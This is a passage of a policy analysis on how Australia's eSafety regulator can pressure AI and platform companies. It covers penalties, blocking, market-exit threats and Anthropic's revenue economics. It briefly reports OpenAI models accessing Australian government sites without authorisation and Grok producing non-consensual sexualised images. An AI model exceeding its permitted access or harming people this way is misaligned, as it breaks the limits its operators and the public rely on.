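If complying cost A$5 million a year in age checks, staff and lost users, delaying it for three years would save about A$13.7 million in today's money. A company that considered only the money would delay if the expected penalty were A$5.9 million and comply if it were A$22.3 million. Under the A$109.2 million maximum, it would comply only if it thought the chance of a penalty was above 58 per cent.

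For a company with Australian assets, doubling the chance of a penalty raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the amount, while cutting the delay from three years to one raises it by only about a fifth. This is an argument for the new evidence powers, which should make cases easier to win. Cases under the under-16 law could soon provide evidence of the actual chance of a penalty. If eSafety sues over all five services and wins, large companies will have to assume that a breach probably leads to a penalty. If it loses, that would suggest 25 per cent is too high.

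A higher maximum penalty puts pressure almost entirely on companies that already have something to lose in Australia. For a company without Australian assets, the expected cost would be only about A$1 million even if the court imposed the whole A$109.2 million.

The estimate leaves out legal bills, senior staff time and the chance that a court will count several breaches separately. It also considers only financial motives, though many companies comply because their lawyers insist on obeying the law in every country where they operate. All of these factors increase the pressure to comply. But a company that expects to gain a generation of users from three years' delay has more reason to resist than the estimate's A$5 million suggests.

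### Private claims

Private suits can add to the expected cost, and claimants don't have to wait for the duty of care to bring them. On 9 October 2026 eight lead applicants began a consumer protection case against Meta in the Federal Court (EconoTimes, *Australian Court Limits Disclosure in Meta Case Over Alleged Harm to Children*, 2026). *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (De Guzman, 2026) describes it as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. The new right to sue under the Digital Duty of Care Act will give future claimants a more direct route.

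Suppose 5,000 children brought a class action worth an average of A$20,000 each, or A$100 million in total, with a 15 per cent chance of success and a five-year wait. For a company with Australian assets, the claim would add about A$8.8 million to the expected cost of delaying. With the A$5.9 million penalty, the total would be A$14.7 million, just above the A$13.7 million the company would save by delaying.

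The effect is proportionally much larger for a company with no Australian assets. Damages compensate the person who suffered the harm, so they are not a penalty under the *Huntington* test, and an American court can enforce them. If claimants could collect half, the same class action would cost that company an expected A$4.7 million or so, about 15 times the regulator's penalty. A company could still argue that the award offends American free speech principles, but that argument would be stronger against a claim about what a chatbot told an adult than against a claim that the company never checked a child's age.

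Lawyers working for a share of the winnings look for defendants who can pay, though, and a companion app company with a dozen staff may have little money in any country. Private suits are therefore most likely against the large companies that eSafety can already reach. They help most with mid-sized companies that have significant revenue but no Australian presence.

### Whether the amount matters

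Some people who follow these cases think the size of a penalty is secondary. EconoTimes' *The government is 'doubling down' on its social media ban* (June 2026) argued that bigger penalties for platforms would not be enough. A stronger version of this view is that companies respond mainly to publicity and court declarations (formal rulings that a company broke the law).

Some evidence supports this. The platforms promised to comply and restricted 4.7 million accounts before eSafety had sued anyone. X spent nearly three years fighting a fine that was trivial for a company of its size, which suggests that it cared about the precedent. In 2000 a French court threatened Yahoo with daily fines unless it kept French users away from Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. Yahoo sued in California to block enforcement, but in January 2001 it also banned the items worldwide, while denying that the French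 order was the reason.

A declaration can also have a longer effect than a fine, because it tells every other company what the law requires and can help private claimants and foreign regulators who are looking at the same product. A frontier developer that sells to banks, schools and governments might lose more from a judge's finding that it knowingly exposed children to self-harm material than from a A$33 million penalty. Declarations can also go against eSafety, as in August 2026, when X won a declaration in its challenge to the messaging standard and changed which rules it has to follow.

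But publicity alone has a mixed record under the under-16 law. eSafety named the five services in March. Stanciuc reported that, according to data published in August, teenagers' use of TikTok had fallen by one percentage point. Parents and companies also learn from every such figure that a platform can fall short for a year without a court case. Publicity probably got the companies to start complying, but the prospect of a case they might lose is more likely to make them finish. The size of a fine matters most to companies that would have to pay it and are weighing it against the cost of compliance, and hardly at all to a site like 4chan.

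eSafety's own surveys could help to separate these effects. It scheduled a follow-up for June and July 2026, before the penalties doubled, and another for November and December, afterwards. If far fewer children have accounts in the later survey, the rise in Meta's removals reflects real enforcement. If the share has barely moved, Meta has mostly been removing accounts that children soon replace.

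## Blocking a service that will not comply

A fine has little effect on a company with no assets in Australia to seize. eSafety can instead try to cut off Australians' access to the service, either by persuading the company to block them or by going to the app stores, search engines and internet providers through which people reach it. This has worked fairly well against small websites that make fake nude images, but eSafety has never tried it against a chatbot that millions of Australians use. Since 2023, action by regulators or a court has cut off a large service in Italy, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, and each time the service returned within six weeks.

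### The order of escalation

eSafety usually begins with the mildest measure that might work. The table lists its options roughly in the order it would use them.

| Step | What it does | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Asks a company to act, with no legal duty to do so | Before the 2021 Act |
| Formal warning | Tells a company that eSafety considers it in breach | 2022 |
| Direction to comply | Orders a company to meet an industry code by a deadline | 2022 |
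| Court case | Seeks a penalty or, in serious cases, an order to stop offering the service in Australia | 2022 |
| Notice to a search engine or app store about illegal content | Requires it to remove a link or an app | 2022 |
| Notice about a service that makes fake nude images | Requires others to remove or block the service | December 2026 |
| Notice to an internet provider | Requires it to block extremely violent material | 2022 |

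eSafety doesn't have to take every step. Under a standard, which needs no direction to comply, it can go from a warning straight to court. It has reached the court stage with Telegram. The law firm Dundas Lawyers reports that eSafety is suing Telegram's Emirati company for allegedly failing to detect and disrupt pro-terror material.

The Federal Court can also order a company to stop providing a service in Australia. eSafety would have to show that the company had broken the Act's content rules at least twice in 12 months and that the service had become a significant risk to the community. This is the closest thing in the 2021 Act to a ban on a chatbot, but the order binds only the company, and one that ignored eSafety from abroad could ignore the court too.

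### Informal requests and the Baumgarten case

Informal requests are quick and cheap, and many companies act on them, but they leave it unclear whether the regulator or the company made the decision. In 2024 Celine Baumgarten, an Australian activist, posted a video on X criticising a "queer club" at a Melbourne primary school. eSafety received a complaint and decided that the post did not meet the legal threshold for adult cyber abuse. It still sent X a notification asking it to consider the complaint under its own terms of service, and X hid the post from Australians.

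Baumgarten went to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which decided in February 2025 that the notification was in effect a removal notice, so she could challenge it. eSafety appealed to the Full Federal Court. The judges did not settle whether eSafety may make informal requests. According to eSafety, Justice Horan was inclined to think its functions can extend to requests with no immediate legal consequences, and the other judges found it unnecessary to reach a conclusion.

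eSafety has since rewritten its template to make clear that a notification is not a legal notice and that the platform doesn't have to act. It also makes more use of formal notifications, which the Act provides for when material meets the legal threshold. The case matters less for AI companies, because eSafety mostly asks them to fix a safeguard and not to hide one person's opinion. But a letter that stresses that it has no legal force is also easier to ignore.

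### Powers over intermediaries

Under the 2021 Act, eSafety can order a search engine to remove a link, or an app store to remove an app, only in connection with the worst illegal material, such as child sexual abuse, and only after a provider has ignored a removal notice in the previous year.

Its power over internet providers is narrower still. It covers material that shows or promotes terrorist acts, murder, torture, rape or violent kidnapping, and each blocking notice lasts up to three months. The power grew out of the 2019 attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the gunman streamed live. Australian providers blocked sites that hosted the video, and that September eSafety directed them to keep blocking them.

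None of these powers would let eSafety order internet providers to block a chatbot for lacking age checks. In Britain, by contrast, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers and app stores to cut off a service that breaks its safety duties. It can also seek similar orders against the payment and advertising companies that support the service.

Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that in early December 2026 eSafety gained the power to issue "removal and blocking notices" for apps and websites that are mainly designed or used to generate fake nude images. The September draft of the law let eSafety send these notices to app stores and search engines, which would have 24 hours to remove the app, the links or the advertising. Companies that failed to do so would face penalties of up to about A$10.9 million at the current rate.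 This part of the draft did not mention internet providers, so the reference to blocking may mean that the final law went further.

Under the draft, eSafety would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the service was mainly for making fake nudes. It would not have to warn the site first or prove in court that it had broken a rule, but the Tribunal could review its decision. Unlike most operators of these sites, Apple and Google have Australian businesses to protect and respond when eSafety contacts them.

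The word "mainly" excludes general assistants from the new notices. Even if Grok made thousands of fake nudes a day, most of its use would be for something else, so eSafety could not use the notices to remove it.

Intermediaries will also have their own duties from late 2027. The Australian Government planned for the duty of care to cover app stores, search engines, hosting companies and internet providers, as well as the services people use through them. eSafety could then ask whether an app store had taken enough care over the chatbots it distributes, without issuing a special notice for each one.

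### "Nudify" services

Nudify services turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude image. eSafety's first target was a British company whose two websites attracted about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. Australian schoolchildren had used the sites to make images of classmates, and the company advertised undressing "any girl" and offered a "schoolgirl" option. On 8 September 2025, eSafety issued the company a formal warning under the standard that took effect in 2024 (eSafety, 2025).

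According to Cyber Daily's *UK-based ‘nudify’ app maker blocks Australian access* (2025), eSafety announced on 27 November that the company had blocked Australians from its services, which by then numbered three. The company initially changed access only for Australians. The services later returned under a new owner with mandatory age checks, but eSafety has not stated whether those checks apply to users in other countries.

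eSafety took a different route with the next service, whose provider was in Argentina. Soon after the Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect in March 2026, eSafety approached the company informally and got no reply. In May it issued a direction to comply, its first under those codes for a systemic failure. The company had 14 days to introduce age checks or risk a penalty of up to A$49.5 million and the loss of its search listings. At that point the service was getting nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month, eSafety (2026) reported, though eSafety's later figure was 50,000.

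MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026) reports that eSafety announced on 26 June that the service and two related ones had withdrawn from Australia. Australians could still see the landing pages, but the content was blurred and nobody could log in. The services said they would stay offline in Australia until they had age checks. Another nudify service, which received a direction in early June, promised to comply within three weeks.

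eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* counts seven services, the most used of their kind in Australia, that had either withdrawn or taken steps to comply. Together they had received hundreds of thousands of visits a month. This is a strong result for a regulator that never had to go to court or send a notice to a search engine in any of these cases. The threat of a penalty probably wasn't the main reason, since Australia would struggle to collect one in Argentina. Blocking one country costs a small site very little, while losing its place in Google's search results could cost it most of its new visitors there.

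It is less certain how much the withdrawals reduced the harm. A student who finds one site blocked can search for another, and eSafety has published traffic figures only for the services it acted against. Age checks also do not stop an adult from making fake nudes of a colleague. Total Australian traffic to nudify sites and children's reports of altered images would be better measures. In September 2025, eSafety said it had received more than twice as many of these reports in 18 months as in the previous seven years combined.

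### Grok in January 2026

Grok was a harder case because it is a general-purpose assistant owned by a frontier developer. Around New Year, X users found they could reply to a woman's photo and have Grok redraw her in a bikini or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

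In the same period, eSafety reported that complaints about Grok had risen from almost none to several. It assessed images of adults under its scheme for intimate images, asked X about its safeguards and noted that more codes would take effect in March. It announced no formal warning or direction that month. The gap between several complaints and millions of images suggests that complaints are a poor way to detect such harm, since many of the women would not have known the images existed.

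Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok while eSafety was still asking questions. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices, and objected that the companies' replies relied mainly on users to report bad images. The table shows how long these blocks and two earlier blocks of large services lasted.

| Service | Country | Blocked | Restored | Days | Where the company made changes |
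|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | 28 | Italy, Europe and, for one setting, worldwide |
| X | Brazil | 30 August 2024 | 8 October 2024 | 39 | Brazil |
| Grok | Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 | 22 | Partly worldwide, partly by country |
| Grok | Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | 12 | Partly worldwide, partly by country |

X had already limited image generation on its platform to paying users on 9 January, the day before the first block. On 14 January it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. It also said it would geoblock the generation of such images where they were illegal. Both measures filtered the service without changing the underlying model. Weeks later, Reuters journalists could still get Grok to make sexualised images of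 people after telling it that those people did not consent.

It's hard to credit the blocks with the worldwide change, because X was also facing investigations that could do it more damage than the loss of Grok's Malaysian users. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. But Malaysia and Indonesia obtained assurances from X before they restored access. Malaysia, with a population only slightly larger than Australia's, got them in 12 days.

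### Italy and Brazil

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, partly because the company had no clear legal basis for using such data in training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI itself then blocked ChatGPT in Italy; the Garante never ordered internet providers to do so. The Garante published a list of conditions less than two weeks later, and OpenAI met enough of them by the end of April to restore access.

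In Italy, users had to confirm that they were at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. OpenAI gave people across Europe a form to object to the use of their data in training. Three days before the service returned, it also gave users everywhere a setting to turn off chat history and keep those conversations out of training. The Italian dispute may have hastened that setting, but business customers worried about confidentiality wanted it too.

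The Garante had two advantages that eSafety lacks. It was enforcing EU privacy law, so OpenAI had reason to expect the same questions from other European regulators. It also acted when OpenAI was much smaller, with little experience of regulators and a strong interest in appearing cooperative.

Brazil's confrontation with X was more hostile. Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused, closed its Brazilian office and failed to name a legal representative. Moraes then ordered internet providers to block the platform, which had roughly 20 million Brazilian users, and threatened to fine anyone who used a VPN to reach it 50,000 reais (about US$9,000) a day. He also froze Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Musk controls, and had about US$3.3 million transferred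 from X and Starlink towards X's fines.

X gave in. It blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid its remaining fines, but did not change its rules for users elsewhere. The case shows that a block can overcome open defiance by a rich company. But Brazil has more than 200 million people and was one of X's largest markets, and the court could seize money as well as cut off users. During the block, the rival social network Bluesky gained more than two million users within days, most of them Brazilian, which gave X a reason to settle before its Brazilian users left for good.

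### What a block cannot stop

Internet providers usually block a site by changing the directory that turns its name into a numerical address. A user who types in the name then gets an error or a warning page. Australian providers already do this for overseas piracy sites under Federal Court orders, so they could do the same for a chatbot within days. Providers can also block the numerical address itself, but unrelated sites often share the same address. In 2013 Australia's corporate regulator tried to block a fraud site this way and cut off about 1,200 others, including one run by a community education group in Melbourne.

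A user can avoid a directory block by choosing a different directory in the phone's settings, or avoid either kind of block with a VPN. When ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found a significant rise in the use of tools for getting around blocks. If a store removes an app, people who have already installed it can keep using it, and new users can often use the website.

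Even an imperfect block deters some people, and it works better against casual users than committed ones. A 14-year-old who looks for a nudify site on impulse may give up after one error page, while an adult who depends on an assistant for work will spend five minutes setting up a VPN. eSafety found that few children used VPNs to get around the under-16 law, but most didn't need one, so this doesn't show how many would use one if a block were effective.

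Blocking a chatbot's own site can leave the same model available elsewhere. During the Italian block, Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. Malaysia blocked Grok's own site, but the Grok account on X kept answering Malaysians and replied to one user that the block was easy to get around. People now use frontier models through office software, phones, coding tools, customer service systems and companion apps. To keep one model away from Australians, eSafety would have to act against every company that uses it, including many that had done nothing wrong.

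An internet provider can't block a model that someone has already saved on a home computer. eSafety reports that Australians have downloaded models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, including images of real children.

eSafety went to the host. In November 2025 it announced that, after it raised concerns, Hugging Face had changed its terms of service to require all account holders to reduce the risk that people would misuse the models they upload to make such material or pro-terror content. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and does nothing, eSafety can take enforcement action. This is one of the clearest worldwide changes in eSafety's record, because the new terms apply to account holders in every country and eSafety had pressed the company about this very problem. But Hugging Face changed a contract, and it can't retrieve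 copies that people already have. A person who wants to share an abusive model can also move it to a less careful host.

### The cost of blocking an assistant

A nudify site with 40,000 visits a month has almost no lawful use that Australians would miss. Inman Grant has said she struggles to see a positive use for such services. If a regulator blocks one by mistake, or for too long, very few people lose anything of value. Blocking a general assistant, however, also removes its harmless answers, which make up most of what it produces.

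Suppose that five million Australians regularly use an assistant and that losing it costs each of them A$5 a week in time and convenience. A four-week block, about as long as Italy's, would cost them A$100 million. If one in 20 paid A$30 a month for a subscription, the company would lose about A$7.5 million. Australians would lose roughly A$13 for each dollar the company lost. The company could make the same estimate and doubt that the regulator would go through with a block.

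The ratio depends heavily on whether people can switch. If four in five users moved at once to an equally good rival, the cost to Australians would fall to A$20 million. If a tenth of the subscribers never came back, the company would lose about A$9 million more over the following year. A block is therefore a more credible threat against one of several similar assistants than against a product with no close substitute. It is also more credible when the rivals have already fixed the problem, since otherwise users would face the same problem after switching.

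Some evidence from Italy suggests that suddenly losing an AI assistant disrupts work. Kreitmeir and Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the two working days after the ChatGPT block and then recovered. Their later analysis found more mixed effects: less experienced programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Assistants were much weaker in 2023 and far fewer people had built their work around them, so both estimates probably understate the effect of a block now.

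The rough sum also leaves out businesses that have built the model into their own products. Blocking the connection their software uses to reach the model could stop a clinic's note-taking system or a bank's help line from working. If the block left that connection open, much of the public could still reach the model through other apps.

A block would also raise constitutional questions. Australia's constitution protects political communication to some extent, and people use assistants to read and write about politics. A court would ask whether the government could have achieved its purpose with a less drastic measure, and for most chatbot failures it could. A company could turn off image editing, close open-ended chat to users who have not shown that they are adults, or stop accepting new Australian accounts until it had fixed the fault. These measures affect far fewer people than a full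 block, so a regulator could keep them in place for months, but each requires the company's cooperation. If the developer wants to stay in Australia, eSafety's obvious tool for demanding them is a direction to comply. If it doesn't, the new notices work only against a service that exists mainly to make fake nudes.

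## Answering a company's threat to leave the market

If blocking a popular assistant would hurt Australians more than its developer, the developer can threaten to leave. Large companies have made such threats in Australia and the European Union, mostly while lawmakers were still debating the legislation. They have seldom left, but have been much more willing to remove a feature or delay a product launch. Australia's new maximum penalty may give them more reason to do so.

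### Leaving, removing a feature and launching late

In a market exit, a company stops serving everyone in a country. Chub AI and several nudify services did this in Australia. A small site needs little more than a geoblock to leave, but a large company has to deal with its staff, advertisers, subscribers and business contracts, so large companies rarely leave completely. Google is the best-known exception. In March 2010, after a cyberattack and years of argument over censorship, it stopped filtering its Chinese search engine and sent users to its Hong Kong site. It lost most of its share of a huge market as a result.

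In a partial withdrawal, the company stays but removes a feature, a model or access for one age group. This can be the result a regulator wants. Character.AI partially withdrew when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s, the product that most worried eSafety.

A delayed launch is the easiest form of withdrawal to miss, because the company doesn't remove a product people already use. In May 2023 Google opened Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, to 180 countries, including Australia. It kept the chatbot out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that Google had told it too little about privacy. Europeans waited about two months longer for a product they had never used, so few had reason to protest.

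### When staying pays

A company that considers only money stays in a country if:

Local profit + value of presence > compliance cost + expected penalties + cost of the precedent

Local profit here means the income the company would lose by leaving, minus the costs it would save. The value of presence covers benefits that don't appear in this year's accounts, such as future growth, government customers and keeping users away from rivals. The cost of the precedent is what the company would pay if other countries saw it comply and copied the rule. Fines for past breaches don't belong in the calculation, because the company owes them whether or not it leaves.

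Anthropic is the easiest frontier developer to test, because it published detailed accounts before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at US$16.956 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent for that quarter. Anthropic does not publish its Australian revenue. The nearest substitute is a figure from its usage research, which found that Australia accounted for 1.6 per cent of Claude.ai traffic in February 2026.

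| Per year | Central case | Low case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global revenue | US$68bn | US$68bn | Third quarter times four |
| Australian share | 1.6% | 1% | Share of use; the low case is an assumption |
| Local revenue | US$1.1bn | US$680m | Calculated |
| Profit lost by leaving, as a share of local revenue | 50% | 11% | Assumption; company-wide margin |
| Local profit | US$540m | US$75m | Calculated |
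| Value of presence | 0 | 0 | Assumption that favours leaving |
| Compliance cost | US$20m | US$20m | Assumption |
| Expected penalties despite an honest effort | US$6m | US$6m | Assumption: 5% chance of a US$170m fine, three years later |
| Cost of the precedent | US$31m | US$31m | Assumption: 25% chance of US$125m in costs elsewhere |
| Gain from staying | US$483m | US$18m | Calculated |

On these figures, Anthropic would be hundreds of millions of dollars a year better off staying in Australia than leaving, and slightly better off even in the low case. The Australian share used here may be too low. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reported in July that Australians were using Claude more than six times as much as Australia's population would predict, up from about four times in February. If the two measures are comparable, Australia's share of use is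 now about 2.3 per cent.

It is less clear how much revenue this use produces. According to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese report on the share-sale documents, about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. If Australia accounted for 1.6 per cent of total revenue, it would provide about a twentieth of the company's foreign revenue, which seems plausible for a rich country that uses the product heavily.

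The 50 per cent margin is the most important input and the least certain. A company that leaves Australia stops paying for the computing that Australians use, but it still has to pay for research and training. The 11 per cent margin is calculated after those fixed costs, so it normally understates the loss from leaving. It is a better guide for a company that is short of chips, because that company could sell the freed capacity to customers elsewhere. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly US$800 billion and expects it to need more.

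Accounting profit is a misleading guide to whether some developers would leave a market. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports growth of nearly 50 per cent in three months, but Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, explains that OpenAI is still far from profitable. If it left every country that didn't cover its share of total costs, it might have to leave all of them. It stays because each market helps to pay for models that it would build anyway. Missing a target adds to the pressure to keep customers, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections.

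### A fine of 5 per cent of global revenue

The government first proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million for breaching the duty of care. That is about US$72 million according to McGuirk, or three or four weeks of Anthropic's estimated Australian revenue. Parliament passed a maximum of 5 per cent of global revenue, which for Anthropic would be about US$3.4 billion, or more than three years of its estimated Australian revenue.

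The maximum fine is 5 per cent of a company's global annual revenue. It therefore exceeds a year's local revenue for any company, large or small, that earns less than 5 per cent of its revenue in Australia.

| Share of global revenue earned in the country | Maximum fine, in years of local revenue |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 |
| 1% | 5 |
| 1.6% | 3.1 |
| 5% | 1 |
| 15% | 0.33 |

The European Union can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its global revenue under the Digital Services Act. For a company that earns 15 per cent of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine equals about five months of its EU revenue. Australia's maximum looks smaller but is much larger relative to what the company would lose by leaving.

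A large maximum fine doesn't automatically drive companies out, because they can comply instead of breaking the law or leaving. A higher fine mainly makes breaking the law less attractive. It makes complying less attractive only if a company fears being fined despite an honest effort, which is why vague duties and very large penalties are a bad combination.

Suppose Anthropic has a 25 per cent chance of being fined if it ignores the duty and a 5 per cent chance if it makes an honest effort to comply. Assume, as in the earlier estimate of an expected penalty, a collection rate of 95 per cent, a delay of three years and a return of 10 per cent a year. Complying then costs Anthropic less than ignoring the duty if it expects a court to impose a fine of more than about US$360 million, a tenth of the maximum. In the central case, it would do better to comply and stay than to leave, even if it expected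 the maximum fine of US$3.4 billion. In the low case, it would leave if it expected a fine of more than about US$650 million, a fifth of the maximum.

A low-profit company would comply only if the likely fine were between a tenth and a fifth of the maximum. It would ignore the duty if the fine were smaller and leave the market if it were larger. The range is this narrow mainly because of the cost of the precedent that complying would set. Without that cost, it would run from about 4 to about 45 per cent of the maximum. Since the European Union and Britain already have similar laws, a company that complies in Australia concedes less than it would have in 2021, so the wider range is probably closer to the truth.

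A company can also withdraw only the part of its business that the duty covers. Subscriptions brought in less than a fifth of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to 东方财富网, and about 47 per cent of its sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google. The developer's duty of care would often not cover a business that buys Claude through Amazon to run inside its own software. On the low figures, Anthropic would earn at most about US$15 million a year from Australian subscribers, less than the assumed US$20 million cost of compliance. Anthropic could then have reason to withdraw the chatbot from the Australian public and keep selling to Australian companies, even if the fine were zero. OpenAI depends more on consumers, so it would gain less from doing this.

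### What companies did after threatening

| Company and date | Rule at issue | Threat or action | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, January 2021 | Australian plan to make platforms pay news publishers | Threatened to withdraw its search engine | Stayed and signed deals with publishers |
| Meta, February 2021 | The same plan | Removed news from its services in Australia | Restored it after eight days, once the government agreed to amendments |
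| OpenAI, May 2023 | Draft EU AI Act | Chief executive Sam Altman said it might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply | Altman said two days later that it had no plans to leave |
| Meta, August 2023 | Canada's Online News Act | Removed news from its services in Canada | The block has lasted more than three years |
| Google, November 2026 | Australia's Digital Duty of Care bill | Warned that it might have to block under-18s from Gmail | Parliament passed the bill 16 days later |

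Neither threat to leave outright was carried out. Google handled about 95 per cent of Australian searches in 2021 and earned more than A$4 billion a year in the country, so leaving would have been very expensive. It would also have handed the market to Microsoft, whose president publicly supported the law and offered to invest in its rival search engine, Bing. Prime Minister Scott Morrison replied that Australia didn't respond to threats. His refusal was believable because Australians could have used another search engine.

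But Google and Meta also got some of what they wanted. The amended law required the treasurer to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before subjecting it to compulsory bargaining, and for years afterwards no treasurer imposed bargaining on either company. By most estimates, publishers received more than A$200 million a year under the voluntary deals. Meta later declined to renew its deals, and the government had no quick way to make it pay.

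Meta could give up news easily because, by its own estimate, news made up less than 4 per cent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. The removal went badly in Australia because Meta also wiped the pages of health departments and emergency services, days before the first Covid vaccinations. In Canada it kept the block much closer to what the law covered, and Reuters reported in August 2023 that Canadians were using Facebook about as much as before. Google had more to lose by removing news from its search engine, and it agreed with the Canadian government to pay C$100 million a year.

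Both news laws imposed obligations for only one kind of content, so a company could avoid them by removing that content. The duty of care applies to a whole service, so a developer could not take a chatbot outside it by removing a single feature. A developer could still remove image editing or long conversations to reduce its risk, but doing so would often make the service safer.

Google's warning that teenagers could be blocked from Gmail was different, because the company presented the block as something the bill might force on it. At a Senate hearing on 9 November, Rachel Lord, who heads policy for YouTube in Australia, objected to a section requiring age checks wherever a child might see pornography. An email account can contain pornography, so Lord feared that the section would cover "everyday communication services like messaging, email and private file storage", as Stan (2026) reports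 in *Google warns Australian safety bill could block teens from Gmail*. Meta, TikTok and Snap raised similar concerns.

Lord named the provision and proposed a fix, which makes the claim easier to assess than Altman's remark about Europe. Google wanted the section to cover only services that exist mainly to distribute pornography, according to Information Age's *Google says Aussies face more age checks under 'duty of care'* (2026). The claim was still partly a lobbying position, since Google would benefit from a narrower section whether or not it intended to shut out teenagers. Blocking under-18s from Gmail would also interfere with their schoolwork and lose Google users who might otherwise stay for decades, so a court challenge or a request for an exemption seems more likely than a block.

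Companies made most of these statements before a law was final, when a threat could still change its text. Once a regulator is enforcing the law, a threat is more likely to concern a particular order or penalty, and eSafety cannot amend the Act to satisfy the company.

### What is different about frontier AI

Losing a frontier model would disrupt Australian businesses in ways that losing news on Facebook did not. People now build these models into customer service, software and office work, and much of that would need to be retested on a replacement. Heavy use makes a developer's threat to leave more serious, but it also means the developer would lose more by leaving. If a company cut off Australian banks over a dispute about children's safety, banks in other countries would wonder whether it might do the same to them.

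Rival suppliers reduce the damage a developer would do by leaving. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, so any one that left would lose revenue to the other two. If they agreed to leave together, they would risk breaching Australian competition law, which bans rivals from agreeing to restrict supply. Chinese developers also offer models that Australian companies can run on their own computers, although these trail the best American models by some months and raise security concerns.

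American suppliers are not fully independent of one another, however. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't easily sort users by nationality, it turned off both models for everyone. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. An Australian company that relied on one of these suppliers and kept the other as a backup could have lost access to the best models of both.

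Local offices and data centres can strengthen either the regulator's position or the developer's. In December 2025 OpenAI and the Australian data centre company NextDC announced plans for a A$7 billion computing campus in Sydney. Before construction, the developer has the stronger position, because it can cancel and ministers want the investment. Once the campus is built, the developer can't move the buildings, and a court can enforce its orders against whatever the developer owns there. But a partner often owns the site, and a data centre in Sydney can still serve customers abroad if the developer withdraws its chatbot from Australia.

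OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that it puts some value on being in Australia. *OpenAI appoints ad sales duo for ANZ push* (McCleery, 2026) reports that in July the company hired two people, one from Meta and one from Google, to sell advertising in Australia and New Zealand. In September it apologised after its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during training and testing in June. *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026) promised to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, though Altman did not. An apology and a trip to Sydney are small commitments, but a company planning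 to leave would have had less reason to make them.

### Who gets the strongest models first

A developer can withhold its best model from a country without leaving the market, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the country's laws. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding security flaws for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a small group of organisations, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

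Australia was not in the first group. On 31 March Anthropic had signed an agreement with the Australian government on AI safety research. It promised to work with the AI Safety Institute and announced A$3 million for partnerships with research institutions (Anthropic, 2026). Yet Australia's ABC (2026) reported on 22 April that local banks, power providers and infrastructure firms had no access to the model. A government spokesperson said Australia was working with Anthropic to learn about new vulnerabilities (The Star, *Australia working with Anthropic over cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, 2026).

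On 16 April Anthropic said it would give UK financial institutions access to Mythos within about a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Australian organisations had to wait until June, when Anthropic extended the programme to up to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The Australia Today's *Australian organisations get access to Anthropic's restricted AI model* reports that the new round covered Australia's closest intelligence partners, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

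Even then, few Australians could tell who had access. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, welcomed the expansion, but none of the nearly 40 companies and government agencies that Capital Brief contacted would confirm that they had the model. The four largest banks did not have it yet. Information Age reported that Australia regained Fable but not Mythos when the United States lifted its June order on the newer models at the end of the month. Niusha Shafiabady, an AI researcher at Australian Catholic University, told the publication that access to overseas models "is not the same as AI sovereignty".

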